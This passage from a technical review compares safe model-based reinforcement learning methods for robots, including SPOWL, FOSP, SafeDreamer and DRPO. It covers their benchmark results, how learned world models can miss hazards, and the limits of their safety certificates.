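FOSP and SafeDreamer each trained for 500,000 steps in the environment, and CPO trained for 10 million. FOSP also had 600 recorded trajectories, a third of them from an unsafe policy, so the comparison with SafeDreamer is uneven. When SafeDreamer, without its planner, received the same recordings, its average return was 12.5 at a cost of 1.0, compared with 16.2 at a cost of 0.5 for FOSP.

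Newer results use lidar readings instead of images. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, present SPOWL, which builds on a world model called TD-MPC2 and plans only three steps ahead. A plan qualifies if its predicted reward is at least the average for the policy's own imagined paths and its predicted cost is at most their average. The robot takes the plan's first action if the value functions rate it at least as good as the policy's action on both reward and cost. Otherwise it follows the policy. After 5 million steps, the returns and costs were:

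| Task | SPOWL | SafeDreamer | CPO | TD-MPC2, no constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal 1 | 26.9 (1.5) | 12.0 (10.3) | 19.2 (31.0) | 27.5 (52.3) |
| Point Goal 2 | 13.7 (4.8) | 5.2 (0) | 3.2 (26.1) | 27.4 (179.0) |
| Point Push 1 | 18.7 (1.8) | 12.5 (7.3) | 2.4 (25.5) | 20.8 (34.2) |
| Point Button 1 | 10.0 (5.4) | 0.1 (0.3) | 1.3 (22.8) | 33.4 (103.3) |
| Car Goal 1 | 31.3 (1.0) | 6.6 (0) | 21.6 (25.6) | 34.8 (51.2) |
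| Doggo Goal 1 | 19.0 (0.3) | 1.1 (0) | 0 (0) | 27.9 (72.6) |
| Ant Goal 1 | 38.9 (2.0) | 0.2 (0) | 0 (0) | 61.0 (70.9) |

SPOWL reached 98% of the unconstrained return on Point Goal 1 and about 90% on Point Push 1 and Car Goal 1, with a cost below 2 on all three tasks. It reached half of the unconstrained return on Point Goal 2 and less than a third on Point Button 1, where hazards are harder to avoid. For comparison, the model-free method CSPO had a return of 23.8 and a cost of 23.7 on Point Goal in 2026, after 10 million steps with a cost limit of 25.

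SafeDreamer performed surprisingly poorly here. On Point Goal 1, it had a lower return and a higher cost than in Cao and colleagues' tests, even though it had ten times as many steps and inputs that are usually easier to learn from. On Ant Goal 1, it couldn't start collecting data because its code needs episodes longer than 16 steps. SPOWL's lead therefore depends partly on how well SafeDreamer was adapted to lidar.

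The low final costs also do not reflect the many violations earlier in training. SPOWL's average cost during training was between 10 and 29 per 1,000 steps, or about 50,000 to 143,000 in total over a run. SPOWL judges a plan's safety relative to the current policy, so while the policy is still unsafe, an equally unsafe plan can pass.

Other recent work applies the approach to different tasks. *VLM-SAFE* (2025) trains a driving policy inside a world model learned from recorded bird's-eye images. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a video world model to train robots that act on images and verbal instructions. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) extends cost prediction to teams of agents. On a typical combat task, the stronger model-free method needed 10 to 20 times as many interactions as this method.

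### A trial on a robot arm

Cao and colleagues also tested FOSP on a real Franka arm, which had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. The arm used images from a fixed camera and readings of its position. After training it on recorded data, they gave it three tasks with unfamiliar obstacles and targets and ran 20 tests per task at each stage.

Before any further training, the arm reached the target in 20% to 40% of tests and hit an obstacle in 50% to 60%. After 40 small updates to the networks, it succeeded in 50% to 65% and collided in 20% to 30%. That collision rate is far from the nearly zero costs in simulation, although Cao and colleagues conclude that FOSP can finish these tasks safely. The arm also collided in 40% to 45% of tests during adaptation, the stage FOSP was designed to make safe.

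### How a world model can miss a danger

A world model that takes images as input needs an encoder that learns which details to keep, whereas a designer who chooses a short list of measurements can make sure it includes the distance to each hazard. The encoder learns mostly by reconstructing the image, and a hazard that covers 8 of 4,096 pixels contributes very little to the reconstruction error. Two kinds of floor that look almost the same may therefore get the same latent state even if only one is dangerous, and then no policy or cost network that uses this state can tell them apart.

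In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a larger latent state led to lower costs. When they removed image reconstruction from the training, the cost did not fall at all, probably because the latent state no longer contained enough detail about hazards. But when Latyshev and colleagues added reconstruction to SPOWL, using lidar, it lowered the reward without improving safety. Lidar readings already give the distances to hazards, so there is less for reconstruction to preserve.

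Sometimes the camera can't see the relevant object. LAMBDA failed at the Point Push 1 task because the box the robot was pushing hid the goal. When As and colleagues made the box partly transparent, the robot learned the task safely. A box could hide a hazard in the same way.

Rare hazards also make the cost network harder to train, and the problem grows as the robot becomes safer and records fewer violations. LAMBDA therefore gives unsafe examples more weight. Cao and colleagues varied the share of unsafe recordings in FOSP's data. The policy often broke the constraint when trained on mostly safe data, and was too cautious to explore when trained on mostly unsafe data.

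Errors then build up over imagined steps because each prediction starts from the previous one. If a model has a 2% chance per step of losing a hazard that is out of view, the hazard will be missing from 26% of imagined paths after 15 steps and from 60% after 45. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) shows an extreme case in which a robot entered a failure region outside the training data on an imagined path, and the model's next prediction put it back in a safe state. A safety estimate based on such paths is far too optimistic.

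Shorter paths reduce this error, but the algorithm then relies more on its estimate of what happens after the path ends. Huang and colleagues tested a planner that used the exact simulator as its model, with a 15-step horizon and no cost value function. It still struggled to stay safe among moving obstacles, so a perfect model doesn't make up for a short horizon.

Optimisation makes all these errors more dangerous because it selects policies with a low predicted cost. Suppose ten routes each have a true cost of 30, the limit is 25, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5. The chance that at least one route appears to meet the limit is 82%. If the algorithm uses the highest of five independent estimates for each route, as LAMBDA does with its five models, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But if all five models make the same errors,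 it remains 82%.

This exploitation of model errors is a common problem, according to As and colleagues, but they don't measure it. Latyshev and colleagues come closer to measuring it. When they trained SPOWL's cost value functions on the lowest of several estimates, the predicted costs were too low and the robot committed dangerous violations. Using the highest estimate made the robot too cautious, so they chose the average.

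Sometimes the main weakness is the method for adjusting the weight on predicted cost, rather than the predictions themselves. In the multi-agent work, a fixed rule that gave predicted cost and reward equal weight met a strict limit that the usual learned weight had missed, so the predictions were apparently good enough.

*When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes correcting for prediction errors while the robot is running. At each step, the method compares the predicted latent state with the one inferred from the new image. It uses recent errors to build a set of plausible latent states, then judges safety by the worst state in the set. This should help when the robot's motion differs from the prediction. It can't reveal a hazard that the encoder leaves out, because the hazard would be missing from both latent states.

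### A long-horizon safety test

The evidence that LAMBDA, SafeDreamer, FOSP and SPOWL are safe comes only from tests. As et al. assume that the true environment is among LAMBDA's plausible models, but they don't prove that five sampled models would include one that is pessimistic enough. ActSafe has a safety theorem, but it doesn't cover the neural networks that ActSafe uses with images.

*Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) presents DRPO, an algorithm meant to give a learned model a more meaningful safety test. It estimates the worst violation that lies ahead instead of adding up costs. DRPO uses an ensemble of five networks and takes short lists of measurements or lidar readings as input, not images.

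Let h be positive when the robot breaks the constraint and at most 0 otherwise. For a hazard, h could be how far the robot is inside its edge, with negative values outside. In the deterministic case, the certificate for an action is

Q = max over all future steps t of γᵗh(sₜ, aₜ).

If Q is at most 0, the robot never breaks the constraint, so this test is stricter than a limit on expected total cost.

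To cover steps beyond its ten-step imagined paths, DRPO learns Q from the recursion

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ)h(s, a) + γ · max{h(s, a), Q(s′, a′)},

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. This isn't equivalent to the definition, and it can miss distant violations. Suppose a robot slides towards a hazard at 1 cm per step and will stop 10 cm inside it. With γ = 0.99, the recursion gives −0.05 when the robot is 50 cm away, so the slide passes as safe. At 30 cm it gives 0.03 and the slide fails the test, but by then it may be too late to brake. The matching recursion would be max{h(s, a), γQ(s′, a′)}, which gives a positive value at both distances.

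The model's predictions are uncertain, so DRPO learns a normal distribution for Q with mean m and standard deviation σ. It treats an action as safe if m + 2σ is at most 0. If the distribution is right, such an action keeps the robot safe with a probability of about 97.7%. The standard deviation σ includes both epistemic uncertainty and the random variation that each network predicts, though Yu and colleagues say that it represents epistemic uncertainty.

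A separate shield policy is trained only to minimize Q. During training, it takes over whenever the main policy's action fails the test. During evaluation, DRPO instead tries about ten mixtures of the two policies' actions and looks for a safe one close to the main policy's action.

Yu and colleagues compared DRPO with seven other methods on pole balancing, simulated quadrotor flight and two Safety Gym tasks, with five runs each. DRPO had the fewest violations during training on all four tasks, though it sometimes earned slightly less reward. Both the uncertainty margin and the shield reduced violations. On the Car task without a shield, a wider margin led to fewer unsafe episodes and hardly changed the reward.

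The 97.7% figure holds only if the learned distribution covers the true value of Q. That distribution comes from the same model whose errors it is meant to guard against, so if all five networks miss a hazard, m and σ can both be too low. Yu and colleagues leave provable safety and tests on physical robots to future work.

In *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2022) bound the probability that a path ever reaches an unsafe state. They train a function B that is never negative, at least 1 in every unsafe state and at most η at the start. In the learned model, B's expected value must never rise from one step to the next. The probability that B ever reaches 1 is then at most η, so if η is 0.05, the probability of reaching an unsafe state is at most 5%.

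This bound applies to the learned model, so the real risk can be higher if the model is wrong. The method also requires a description of the unsafe region, and the motion must have no sudden jumps. Wang and colleagues therefore exclude Safety Gym, where a robot's motion changes abruptly when it touches an object.
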